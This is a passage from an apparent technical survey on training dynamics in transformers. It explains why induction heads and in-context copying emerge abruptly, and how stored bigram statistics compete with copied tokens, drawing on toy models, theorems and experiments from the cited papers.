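Copying accuracy stays low for much of training, then climbs most of the way to its final value in a small part of the run. The learning order alone does not explain this pattern. Theorem 3 can't describe it because the theorem's single large steps make up for the weak gradients that slow ordinary training.

### The jump in language models

Olsson and colleagues found the same late, sudden rise in language models. They measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This fall was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and stayed there. A fall of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly improved faster,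 which showed as a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed neither the sudden rise in in-context learning nor the bump.

Predictions changed most where text repeats. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the last part of "Dursleys" became easier to predict because the name had occurred before. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because until then "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley".

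Blending each key with the previous token's key also made the jump come earlier in models with two or more layers, which is evidence that the circuit causes the jump. Olsson and colleagues are cautious about the largest models, for which they had only 15 snapshots of training. They also note that models might learn at this point to pass information between layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other in-context abilities at the same time.

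The jump can also come much earlier. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites later work that found it anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens into training, and fits the number of updates before the onset with

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

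The theories in the previous sections mostly use population gradients, which do not depend on batch size. The exponent of 0.37 presumably comes from sampling noise, since the onset moved much less once batches exceeded 128 sequences.

### Three numbers multiplied together

The third step of Theorem 3 suggests a reason for the delay. Looking back at the trigger raises the correct token's score in proportion to the product of the output memory's strength, the matching memory's strength, and the attention to the previous token. If all three are small, improving one of them hardly changes the prediction.

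The smallest example has three numbers whose product should be 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

If each number starts at 0.01, $a$ grows at a rate of only 0.0001. With infinitely small gradient steps, the three numbers stay equal, and their common value $x$ follows $\dot x = x^2(1 - x^3)$. While $x$ is small, this gives

$$x(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/x_0 - t}.$$

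It takes 50 units of time to get from 0.01 to 0.02, and another 25 to get to 0.04. The product is still below 10% of its target at time 97, and by time 100 it has reached 90%. Fixing some of the numbers at 1 from the beginning changes the curve:

| Numbers still training, each from 0.01 | Time to 10% of the target | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Two | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
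| One | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

With two numbers, growth is exponential at first, so there is still a plateau, but halving the starting values lengthens it by only 0.7 units of time. With three numbers, halving the starting values doubles the length of the plateau. With one number, there is no plateau, and the loss falls fastest at the start.

Singh and colleagues studied the same loss with three vectors in place of the numbers. They proved that the plateau comes from a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. In the three-number example, the saddle is where all three numbers are zero.

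Copying differs from this simple product because attention starts uniform, not at zero. The output memory and then the matching memory can therefore start to form from zero weights, as in the first two steps of Theorem 3, but longer contexts weaken the signal for each.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked this out for two factors. Their model has to find the one relevant vector among $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$ and apply a fixed linear map to it. If $w$ measures how well the model has learned the map and $\Delta$ is the relevant position's lead in attention score, then near the start

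$$\dot w = \frac{1 + \Delta}{\sqrt d\; T}, \qquad \dot\Delta = \frac{w}{\sqrt d\; T}.$$

The 1 in the first equation comes from uniform attention. This term lets $w$ grow first. $w$ then drives the growth of $\Delta$, and after that each speeds up the other. The plateau lasts for a time proportional to $\sqrt d\; T$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers to recall the partner of a token from a list of $n$ pairs. Both attention layers formed in a single jump. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as $n^{2.25}$, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. This growth is close to the quadratic emergence time that Muşat and colleagues proved. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to form together and each adds to the delay.

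However, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) reports abrupt in-context learning in a one-layer transformer, so a jump does not require two layers. This is compatible with the product account, since even one attention layer multiplies what the later weights receive. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) likewise trace the plateau in shallow transformers to slow learning of attention, and they change the plateau's length by intervening on the attention maps.

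Longer contexts delay the onset in the recall task, but in language models they bring it forward, measured in updates. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* attributes this to longer contexts supplying more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, which outweighs the harder search. But raising only the share of passages with a repeated pair made the attention score rise more steeply without making the rise start significantly earlier. A stronger copying signal should also have shortened the plateau, as repetition did in the recall task, where it made learning up to four times faster.

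Accuracy makes the change look more sudden than it is, because it depends only on whether the correct token ranks first. That token can rise from last place to second without changing accuracy. In a 256-character sequence of uniformly distributed characters, the most common wrong character typically occurs about nine times. The correct position needs roughly 2% of the attention for its character to outrank that one. A lead of 1 in attention score over the other positions gives it 1.1%, and a lead of 3 gives it 7.3%, so most of the rise in accuracy happens between those two leads, though recall scores can improve long before then.

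### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

In their clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues held part of a transformer's computation in its finished state throughout training, much like fixing a number at 1 in the toy loss. Each sequence had two labeled images of handwritten characters and a third image from the same class as one of them. The task used 50 classes and five labels, and the labels assigned to the classes changed from sequence to sequence.

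Accuracy first stalled at 50%, because the model had learned to choose between the two labels present but not to match the images. This is the counterpart of the unigram plateau in Markov chains. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%. For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head:

| Supplied throughout training | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
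| First-layer attention to the previous token | Similar jump |
| The whole first layer | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying from the retrieved label to the output | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| The whole matching operation, across both layers | Smooth, with no jump |

The last two rows correspond to a single free number in the toy loss. From these curves, Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting subcircuits cause the jump:

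- **The first layer** attends to the previous token and writes it into the current position. This covers the previous-token memory $W_K^1$ and the remapping $W_O^1 W_V^1$, which Bietti and colleagues froze.
- **Second-layer matching** compares the query with those traces, which is the job of the matching memory $W_K^2$.
- **Copying** turns the retrieved label into a prediction. It covers the output memory $W_O^2$ and the value matrix $W_V^2$.

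Supplying the previous-token attention alone changed little, which is not what we would expect from a simple product of equally small numbers. The short sequences may explain this, because the first label is in second place and even uniform attention gives half its weight to the image before it. In a sequence of 256 characters, the starting share is usually far smaller, so supplying the pattern might help more. The experiment also shows that an ordinary transformer has to learn the remapping, a step that the simplified model avoids.

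The three parts respond to different properties of the data. When each part was trained on its own, adding image classes slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels made copying, but not matching, learn much more slowly. Either change delayed the jump in the full model. The memory account predicts this, since $W_K^2$ stores one pair per class and $W_O^2$ stores one pair per label. When pairs are equally frequent, adding more leaves fewer examples, and a smaller gradient, for each.

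In separate runs, Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads at a time. Every head learned the task, but the jump came at different times, even though all the runs began from the same initial weights. In the toy loss with three factors, a modest difference in starting values greatly changes the wait before the jump, which could explain why the heads differed.

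### Three numbers inside softmaxes

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, put the softmaxes back into a model with three trainable numbers. Muşat and colleagues identify these with their own, so $w_{\text{out}}$, $w_{\text{match}}$ and $w_{\text{prev}}$ can keep their names. The context lists $n$ items with their labels, out of $M$ possible labels, and then repeats an item. The loss is

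$$L = \log\!\big(1 + (n-1)\,e^{-z} + (M-n)\,e^{-z'}\big),$$

$$z = w_{\text{out}}\,\frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2n}, \qquad z' = w_{\text{out}}\,\frac{e^y}{e^y + 2n}, \qquad y = w_{\text{match}}\,\frac{e^{w_{\text{prev}}}}{e^{w_{\text{prev}}} + n}.$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels not in the context. The fraction in $y$ comes from the first layer.

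Before matching begins, $y$ and $z$ are both zero, so the model cannot tell the labels in the context apart. It can still increase $w_{\text{out}}$ to rule out the absent ones. With Reddy's values of $n = 8$ and $M = 32$, this raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the starting point only $w_{\text{out}}$ has a gradient, with a size of

$$\frac{M - n}{M(2n+1)} = 0.044.$$

The other two must wait. While the numbers are small,

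$$z \approx \frac{w_{\text{out}}\, w_{\text{match}}}{(2n+1)(n+1)},$$

so the signal for matching is proportional to $w_{\text{out}}$. When $w_{\text{out}}$ has reached 1, $w_{\text{match}}$ still grows at a rate of only about 0.006. The signal for $w_{\text{prev}}$ contains both of the other numbers. The model therefore behaves like a product near the start, and the exponentials then steepen the fall in the loss. Reddy describes a slow rise in $w_{\text{out}}$ that ends in a "cliff", where the two attention numbers grow quickly.

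This predicts that copying will be harder to learn when the context contains every possible label ($M = n$). There are then no absent labels to rule out, so all three gradients vanish at zero and the starting point becomes a saddle. Reddy tested this in a minimal version of the transformer with eight labels. Two of six runs learned to copy, and the other four slowly settled into a worse solution. The full transformer also learned reliably only when $M$ exceeded $n$.

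According to the equations, training can leave the saddle in a wrong direction, with $w_{\text{out}}$ and $w_{\text{match}}$ both negative. The head then attends away from the correct label, and its output lowers the score of whatever it retrieves. In the bigram task, almost all 65 characters appear in the context, but training still avoids the saddle because the outputs are over-represented.

### A jump in the amount of data

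Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study how the finished network depends on the number of training sequences, not how it changes during training. They consider only the first layer's task, in which a single attention head receives a sequence of random tokens and must output the previous token at every position. Their Bayesian theory gives each attention pattern a probability, which is higher the better the pattern fits the data and the smaller the weights it needs. The theory predicts that training ends at the most probable pattern.

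Under a softmax, partly learned attention is a poor compromise. The penalty on the weights grows with the square of the correct position's score lead over the others, but a small lead shifts almost no attention to that position. With 256 positions, the correct one needs a lead of 5.5 to receive about half the attention, and the penalty is then about 30 times that for a lead of 1. With little data, uniform attention is the best solution. As the data increase, a second solution with strong previous-token attention becomes better, and the optimum switches to it without passing through intermediate strengths of attention.

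In theory, the switch occurs at a number of sequences that grows as $L \ln^2 L$, where $L$ is the sequence length. In the experiments, the loss dropped abruptly at about 300 sequences. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the head began to use the context at around 100 sequences and attended to all positions equally. The previous-token pattern then emerged gradually with more data.

The product account produces a jump without a softmax, but it need not conflict with Lavie and colleagues' theory. In the product account's toy model, data are unlimited and training reaches the same endpoint from any positive start, so only the wait before the jump varies. Lavie and colleagues instead compare endpoints. Their result suggests a further reason for sharpness when data are scarce, but it is not a test of whether the three memories multiply, because their setup contains only one of them.

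Lavie and colleagues also conclude that the softmax transition has no warning signs before the threshold. This conclusion is about a series of networks trained on increasing amounts of data, so it does not conflict with Howe's forecasts, in which attention to the previous token rose well before copying began in the same run. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether adding the second layer would change the kind of transition.

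## Why global bigrams are learned before copying

The full bigram task requires the model to predict some tokens from the stored Shakespeare statistics and others by copying. When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together on every token, the model learned the bigrams long before it could copy.

### Training all four matrices together

The run used three random triggers per sequence, uniformly drawn outputs and $d = 128$. Bietti and colleagues measured the loss separately on ordinary tokens and repeated outputs, and tracked the recall scores and the KL error of $W_F$. The loss on ordinary tokens and the error of $W_F$ dropped in the first iterations, while the loss on repeated outputs took longer to fall.

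The recall score of the output memory $W_O^2$ also rose early, so not every part of the copying circuit forms after the bigrams are learned. Learning $W_O^2$ early barely improves copying while attention is still close to uniform. Bietti and colleagues attribute the remaining delay in copying to the two key-query matrices.

In joint training, the model learns global bigrams before copying because it can learn them faster. Copying does not depend on the bigrams. In the freezing experiments, a model without $W_F$ learned to copy almost perfectly when trained with a loss on repeated outputs alone.

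### The size of the first updates

$W_F$ receives the current token's embedding at full strength, while the output memory receives an average over the whole context, where the answer may appear at only one of $T$ positions.

To compare the two, suppose that "h" makes up 5% of the text and that "e" follows it half the time. Three other characters are the triggers, each also 5% of the text. All matrices start at zero, the embeddings are orthogonal, and the loss is an average over all positions. By Lemma 1, one step of size $\eta$ gives the pair (h, e) in $W_F$ the weight

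$$\eta \times 0.05 \times \Big(0.5 - \frac{1}{65}\Big) \approx 0.024\,\eta.$$

About 15% of predictions follow a trigger, and one in 65 of those has the answer "b". Theorem 3 counts a single earlier "b" among 256 positions, which gives the pair for "b" in $W_O^2$ the weight

$$\eta \times \frac{0.15}{65} \times \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.000009\,\eta.$$

In the full task, "b" follows every appearance of its trigger and so fills about 5% of the context. This strengthens the signal, but it is still about 200 times weaker than the bigram signal. The dilution weakens the update, and it also weakens the stored pair's effect on the prediction, because the head still retrieves "b" only weakly.

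| Stored pair | Strength in the input | Weight after one step | Added to the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "h" to "e" in $W_F$ | 1 | $0.024\,\eta$ | $0.024\,\eta$ |
| "b" to "b" in $W_O^2$, "b" at 5% of positions | 0.05 | $0.00012\,\eta$ | $0.000006\,\eta$ |
| "b" to "b" in $W_O^2$, one "b" in 256 | 0.004 | $0.000009\,\eta$ | $0.00000004\,\eta$ |

The recall score of $W_O^2$ can therefore rise long before the predictions improve, since it depends only on rank.

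The composition of the text adds to the difference. In this example, 85% of predictions follow ordinary characters and provide no practice in copying.

The bigram loss is also convex in $W_F$, so gradient descent can reduce it steadily even before any other matrix has been learned. Under frozen attention, by contrast, even the best $W_O^2$ can only predict from an average, and better predictions require both attention memories.

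Only part of this argument has a proof. Bietti and colleagues proved the gradient formula and convexity for a matrix whose input is a single token. They derived the factor $1/(NT)$ for $W_O^2$ in a simplified model without $W_F$. They support the order in joint training with an experiment and a heuristic remark that the current token is a strong predictor, while the output of untrained attention looks mostly like noise. The numbers in the table are also rough, because they cover one step from zero and leave out what ordinary tokens contribute to $W_O^2$.

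Theorem 3 leaves out $W_F$ on the grounds that triggers dominate the loss once $W_F$ has stored the bigrams. Strictly, they dominate only the average gradient. The loss on ordinary characters stays well above zero because the text is partly random, but the prediction errors on those characters average out in the gradient.

### How the data affect copying

The same calculation shows how the triggers should affect the speed of learning. If there are $K$ triggers and each makes up a share $f$ of the text, a share $Kf$ of predictions follow a trigger, and each output fills about $f$ of the context. The first update to an output pair is then proportional to

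$$\frac{K f^2}{N}.$$

Tripling the number of triggers would triple the signal's strength, and tripling how often each trigger appears would make the signal nine times as strong.

Bietti and colleagues varied the triggers and found three changes that slowed copying. They used the recall scores to trace each one to a memory, and present the explanations as hypotheses:

| Change | Memory that learns more slowly | Proposed reason |
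|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers | $W_O^2$ | Fewer output tokens in the data |
| Only rare fixed triggers (the 6th to 10th most common characters) | $W_O^2$ | Fewer output tokens in the data |
| Random instead of fixed triggers | Key-query matrices, especially $W_K^2$ | More trigger pairs to store |

With fixed triggers, every sequence can train the same few pairs in the matching memory. A character that makes up 1% of the text is a trigger in only about 3% of sequences when three triggers are chosen at random, so its pair gets far fewer examples. The recall test is also easier for fixed triggers, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the copying loss also fell more slowly with random triggers.

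The choice of training outputs also affects how well a model copies. Bietti and colleagues trained one model on uniformly drawn outputs and another on outputs drawn from the Shakespeare bigrams, then tested both models on both kinds. The model trained on uniform outputs copied well in both tests. The model trained on bigram outputs was less accurate when the outputs were uniform.

The model trained on bigram outputs also stored fewer of the right pairs in $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$. One reason is that bigram outputs are less diverse, so some characters are rarely the answer. Another is that $W_F$ can already predict many of the outputs. If "h" is a trigger and its output is "e", a bigram memory that gives "e" a probability of 0.5 has already halved the error that would train the copying circuit. The recall score of $W_K^1$ was similar in both models. Bietti and colleagues suggest this is because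 attending to the previous token is useful whatever the outputs are.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports a related threshold in sequences generated from the bigram statistics of web text. It measures how often a token recurs after an earlier pair "a b", and how reliably "b" then follows again. Calling these the frequency $P_A$ and the reliability $P_B$, the fitted boundary for induction heads to form is

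$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}.$$

If 10% of tokens are such repeats, "b" has to return about 37% of the time, compared with about 89% if only 1% are. Reliability therefore matters more than frequency, and a model learns little about copying from repeats where "b" often fails to return.

Another experiment in the same work suggests that global bigrams can help induction heads form. When the underlying distribution made each token independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both set to 90%, though other measures showed partial copying. Dependence between consecutive tokens can't be a general requirement, since the tokens in Theorem 3 are also independent apart from the trigger and its output. Without local structure, training may not have pushed these models enough to start using earlier tokens.

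### Generic words and copied words

In the bigram task with fixed triggers, the two kinds of prediction apply at different positions, but natural text often allows both at the same position. After "John gave a book to", the next word could be "the", which often follows "to", or "Mary", if the text has mentioned her. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, added this conflict to the task. After each occurrence of a single fixed trigger, the next token was the sequence's own output with probability $1 - \alpha$, and otherwise a generic token $\tau$ shared by all sequences.

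Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with nonlinear feed-forward layers and $\alpha = 0.5$. Within a few steps, it predicted $\tau$ after the trigger with high probability. It learned to copy the output only later. At the end of training, it gave $\tau$ a probability of about 0.5, the correct value for this data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the model gave the copied output a probability of about 0.98. That feed-forward layer therefore stored the association between the trigger and $\tau$, and attention did almost all of the copying.

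Their first theorem explains why $\tau$ ends up there. It concerns a one-layer model in which every position already contains its predecessor, with a linear feed-forward matrix and a value matrix that both start at zero. After one gradient step, the lead of $\tau$ over all other tokens is about

$$\alpha\,\eta_f \ \text{ from the feed-forward matrix}, \qquad \frac{\alpha\,\eta_v}{N} \ \text{ from attention},$$

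where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the two step sizes. The factor $1/N$ arises because the feed-forward matrix receives the trigger's embedding every time, while the value matrix receives the average of a different random context, and two such averages overlap only slightly.

Sampling noise widens the gap. The number of sequences needed for a reliable signal grows logarithmically with $N$ for the feed-forward matrix and linearly for the value matrix. Chen, Bruna and Bietti regard this noise as a key factor. It probably matters less in their experiment, where $N = 65$ and a batch has 512 sequences, than it would with a vocabulary of 50,000. The theorem compares two places to store $\tau$, so it does not by itself show when copying will begin.

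A second theorem covers the next stage, assuming unlimited data. Once the feed-forward matrix predicts $\tau$ at the right rate, one step on the key-query matrix makes the head attend more to positions after the trigger, and most to those that hold the real output. Attending to $\tau$ helps little because the model already predicts $\tau$ correctly on average, whereas it still underpredicts the real output. The positions that hold the real output lead those that do not follow a trigger by at least order $N^{-3}$, and those that hold $\tau$ by at least order $N^{-4}$.

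The trained two-layer model showed the same preference. Chen, Bruna and Bietti also trained a model on data without $\tau$, and its head attended to every position after the trigger. When they continued training on data with $\tau$, the head stopped attending to the positions that held $\tau$. Learning the generic association first can therefore shape what the copying circuit later attends to.

This separation requires a feed-forward layer. In a model without one, the value matrix stored both kinds of association, with $\tau$ confined to a small part of the matrix that the researchers could remove separately.

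Chen, Bruna and Bietti found a similar order in the Pythia model with a billion parameters. They used 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the". The correct name began to gain probability after 500 steps, and after 2,000 steps the model gave it a higher probability than both "the" and the other name. The model therefore made generic predictions before it used the context, but the task doesn't isolate simple copying. It requires more than an induction head because the model must also avoid the repeated name.

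In the trained Pythia model, replacing feed-forward matrices with low-rank approximations weakened the predictions of generic words. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, while the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. The model recalled "Spain" as a stored fact rather than copying it from the prompt, so the feed-forward layers here cannot store only generic words.

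### A delay that comes from attention itself

Copying can also come late in a model with no feed-forward layers at all. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved this for a target with two parts. The input is a sequence of $L$ random numbers. The first part of the target is the number two places before the last, $x_{L-2}$, which they call a 4-gram because it depends on only the three most recent inputs. The second part is a soft version of copying:

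$$\sum_{s=2}^{L-1} x_s\, \rho_s, \qquad \rho_s \propto \exp\!\big(w_\star^2\, x_L\, x_{s-1}\big).$$

It averages the earlier numbers, giving more weight to those whose predecessor matches the last number. The two parts have weights $\alpha_\star/(1+\alpha_\star)$ and $1/(1+\alpha_\star)$. Wang and colleagues avoided 2-grams and 3-grams because the model could learn them almost at once from the last two inputs, which the first layer already makes available.

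They trained the first layer by itself until it copied each number to the next position. They then trained two second-layer heads together, one attending by distance and the other by content. With small starting weights of size $\sigma$ and long sequences, training went through four phases:

1. The model learns the 4-gram part in a time that does not grow with $L$. Its loss falls by at least 99%, while at least 99% of the copying loss remains.
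2. The copying loss stays on a plateau.
3. The copying loss falls to 1% of its plateau value.
4. Both parts converge to the exact solution.

The plateau lasts for a time of order

$$\frac{(1+\alpha_\star)^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{w_\star^2}.$$

Doubling the sequence length doubles this time. Raising $\alpha_\star$ from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long, while halving $\sigma$ from 0.01 adds only about 15%. The theorem gives the same order for the time at which the third phase ends, so the evidence that the drop is sudden comes mainly from the exponential growth of the attention weight and from simulations.

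Wang and colleagues identify two causes of the delay. One is that a content score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight. The two weights stay equal during training, so the score is proportional to $w^2$, where $w$ is their shared value, and its derivative is proportional to $w$. A small weight therefore grows slowly at first. The distance head's score is linear in its parameter, so it has no such delay.

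The other cause is that the copying loss starts out much smaller than the 4-gram loss. The copying target is an average of many random numbers that mostly cancel, so its initial loss is of order $1/L$. In a simulation with $L = 40$ and $\alpha_\star = 1$, the 4-gram loss started about 35 times higher than the copying loss.

Neither cause transfers directly to the bigram task. Bietti and colleagues fixed the query matrices at the identity, which makes the attention scores linear in the trained weights and removes the first cause. The second depends partly on a target that averages so much, whereas a repeated output in the bigram task is a single character, and failing to predict it adds a lot to the loss. The 4-gram part is also a copy from a fixed distance, while global bigrams are a stored table of which character tends to follow which. The proof is therefore better evidence that attending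 by content takes longer to learn than attending by distance.

Wang and colleagues also trained both layers of a standard two-layer transformer together on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The positional parameters grew first. The query and key weights grew slowly and then faster, and the loss left its plateau as they grew. The researchers measured the overall size of the weights, so the experiment supports the first cause but does not show that induction heads ended the plateau.

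### From word frequencies to copying in language models

Language models learn general statistics in order of complexity. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the predictions of both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) first approached unigram frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and later moved away from both. Unigram frequencies probably come first because every token in the data is evidence for them, while the bigram probabilities for a given token can be learned only where that token appears.

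Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the result to 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the models' word probabilities with $n$-gram probabilities, which depend on the previous $n - 1$ words. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for two-word sequences, and so on up to five. Word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities at the point in training when word frequency had the most influence.

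The same stages appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that process text without standard attention. Early learning of short-range statistics therefore doesn't depend on a contrast between feed-forward layers and attention. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may be the main cause. But they did not measure copying, and they rely on earlier work for the claim that induction heads form after the model learns $n$-grams.

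These stages resemble those in the Markov-chain experiments of Edelman and colleagues, but the models in those experiments counted tokens within the current sequence. The language models first learn frequencies that hold across the training data, and $W_F$ stores these frequencies.

The full progression is clearest in a small model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters on natural text. They divided training into stages using a measure of how many directions the weights can move in without changing the loss, and examined what the model learned in each. It learned bigrams in the first stage and longer common sequences in the second. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. *Embryology of a Language Model*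 (2025) describes the second stage more broadly, as including patterns with gaps between the tokens.

That model had no feed-forward layers, so it too learned bigrams early without a $W_F$. Its attention patterns, like prefix-matching scores, can't show which of the two attention memories starts to form first.

The order also depends on the architecture. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a layer that can blend each position's keys and values with those of its neighbour, which makes copying much easier to learn. It argues that with suitable starting weights such a model could copy before any training, whereas the bigrams of a language have to come from data. An ordinary transformer learns the bigrams first because it has to build the copying circuit from scratch.

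Another stage follows copying. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, during training on questions where copying from the prompt competes with the correct answer. The direct contribution of the heads that favoured copying peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion training tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. Yet silencing copying heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion, so the model still used them after other parts had taken over producing the answer.

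## How the model chooses between a stored bigram and a copied token

After training, two of the four matrices can favour different characters at the same position. For example, after an "h", the bigram memory may score "e" highest, while the output memory favours the "k" that followed an earlier "h". The model adds the two sets of scores, and Bietti and colleagues' construction does not determine which set should be larger.

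When the triggers are fixed, the model can avoid the conflict by leaving them out of $W_F$. This doesn't work when the triggers are random, because an "h" is a trigger in some sequences but an ordinary character in most others, where predicting the next character requires the bigram statistics for "h" in $W_F$.

### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

Wang and Sato calculated the combined score for a model whose two attention memories are strong enough to make attention sharp. If the current token is $q$, the score of a candidate $v$ is approximately

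$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi_b(v \mid q) + \tau_3\, \frac{f(v) + \mathbb{1}\{v = q\}\,\mathbb{1}\{z_1 = q\}}{\sum_{v'} f(v') + \mathbb{1}\{z_1 = q\}}.$$

Here $f(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has followed $q$ in the sequence, and $\tau_3$ is the multiplier on the output memory. Unless the sequence begins with $q$, the fraction is simply $v$'s share of the earlier continuations of $q$. Writing $s_v$ for that share and applying the softmax gives

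$$p(v \mid q) \propto \pi_b(v \mid q)\; e^{\tau_3 s_v}.$$

Copying therefore multiplies the stored probability by a factor that depends on $\tau_3$ and the share $s_v$. Suppose the copied token has a global probability of 0.001 and its strongest rival has 0.3. The copied token wins only if its factor exceeds 300, which requires $\tau_3 s_v > \log 300 \approx 5.7$.

| Global probability of the copied token | $\tau_3$ needed as the only continuation | $\tau_3$ needed as half of the continuations |
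|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.000001 | 12.6 | 25.2 |

At $\tau_3 = 5.7$, the copied token and its rival each have a probability of about 23%. The copied token reaches 90% when $\tau_3$ is about 9.1. In the literal construction, where $\tau_3 = 1$, copying can multiply a probability by at most 2.7, so it rarely overrides the stored statistics.

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a token with a stored score of $-0.5$ has the same advantage over one with $-7$ as it would if the scores were 6.5 and 0. Wang and Sato describe global knowledge as purely suppressive because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, but stored scores can still give one token an advantage over another.

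As the last row of the table shows, the small number $\epsilon$ that replaces zero probabilities determines how strong copying must be before the model can predict a pair that never occurs in Shakespeare. All unseen pairs get the same penalty, so their ranking depends only on the context.

Training with random triggers gives a separate threshold for $\tau_3$. A character that makes up 5% of the text is one of three triggers in roughly 15% of sequences, and its output is then equally likely to be any of the 65 characters. Even a character that never follows it in Shakespeare therefore has an overall probability of about $0.15/65 = 0.0023$ of following it. A bigram memory trained by itself on every token would learn this mixture instead of the pure Shakespeare table. Copying such a character would then need a $\tau_3$ of about 4.7 to outscore one with a Shakespeare probability of 0.3.

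The two indicator terms in the formula cover a sequence that begins with $q$, where the head also retrieves $q$. After one earlier pair, the head favours $v$ and $q$ equally, and the stored statistics break the tie. In "abe ma", this favours "b" if "ab" is more common in Shakespeare than "aa". Retrieving $q$ also weakens copying relative to other tokens. In the example with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.3, the required $\tau_3$ rises from 5.7 to 11.4 after one earlier pair, and is still 6.3 after nine.

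With sharp attention, it makes no difference where in the sequence a continuation occurred. With every pair stored at weight 1, it does. Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ have each followed $q$ once, at positions $t_1 < t_2$. The weak-memory formula of Wang and Sato gives $v_2$ the higher copying score if

$$t_2 - t_1 < \frac{t_1 + e - 1}{e}.$$

For $t_1 = 100$, the later token scores higher if it comes at most 37 positions after the earlier one. Its position holds traces of both earlier copies of $q$, but its first-layer average covers more tokens, which dilutes those traces. In a sequence of 256 tokens with a gap of 10, the two scores differ by only about 0.00003, which is enough to decide between the tokens only when their stored scores are equal.

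### A test with conflicting pairs

To test the sharp-attention formula, Wang and Sato trained a two-layer transformer with relative positions on capitals and countries from the Google Analogy Dataset, a collection of word-analogy questions. The vocabulary had 232 words and a comma. They gave each source word one true partner and ten false ones, so "Tokyo" usually preceded "Japan" but sometimes preceded another country. Their recipe gives the true partner a probability between about 50% and 91%. Each training sequence also had five random triggers with outputs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

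For the test, they chose a capital $A$ and two words $B_1$ and $B_2$ that the model had not learned as global partners of $A$. Each prompt listed several copies of "$A B_1$", then several copies of "$A B_2$", and ended with $A$. They varied the number of copies of each pair across 1,000 prompts and recorded the model's prediction.

The formula allows only $B_1$, $B_2$, or the most probable stored partner of $A$ as the prediction here. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ have equal stored scores, the more frequent one should beat the other. The stored partner has its best chance when the counts are equal, because neither $B_1$ nor $B_2$ can then receive more than $\tau_3/2$.

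The results match most of these predictions. The model predicted $B_1$ more often as its count rose, and the more common prediction switched from one word to the other when the counts were nearly equal. Stored partners appeared more often at equal counts, as expected, but they also appeared more often when nearly all the pairs were of one kind, where the formula makes copying strongest.

Wang and Sato explain the second increase by assuming that $B_1$ and $B_2$ have such different stored scores that $B_1$ loses to the stored partner even with the full $\tau_3$, while $B_2$ wins until it becomes too rare. The difference must be large. For example, in a prompt with ten pairs, $B_2$ might still win with two of them but lose with one, while $B_1$ loses even with nine. The stored score of $B_2$ must then exceed that of $B_1$ by more than $0.7\,\tau_3$. At $\tau_3 = 10$, that makes $B_2$ over 1,000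 times as probable as $B_1$ in the bigram memory.

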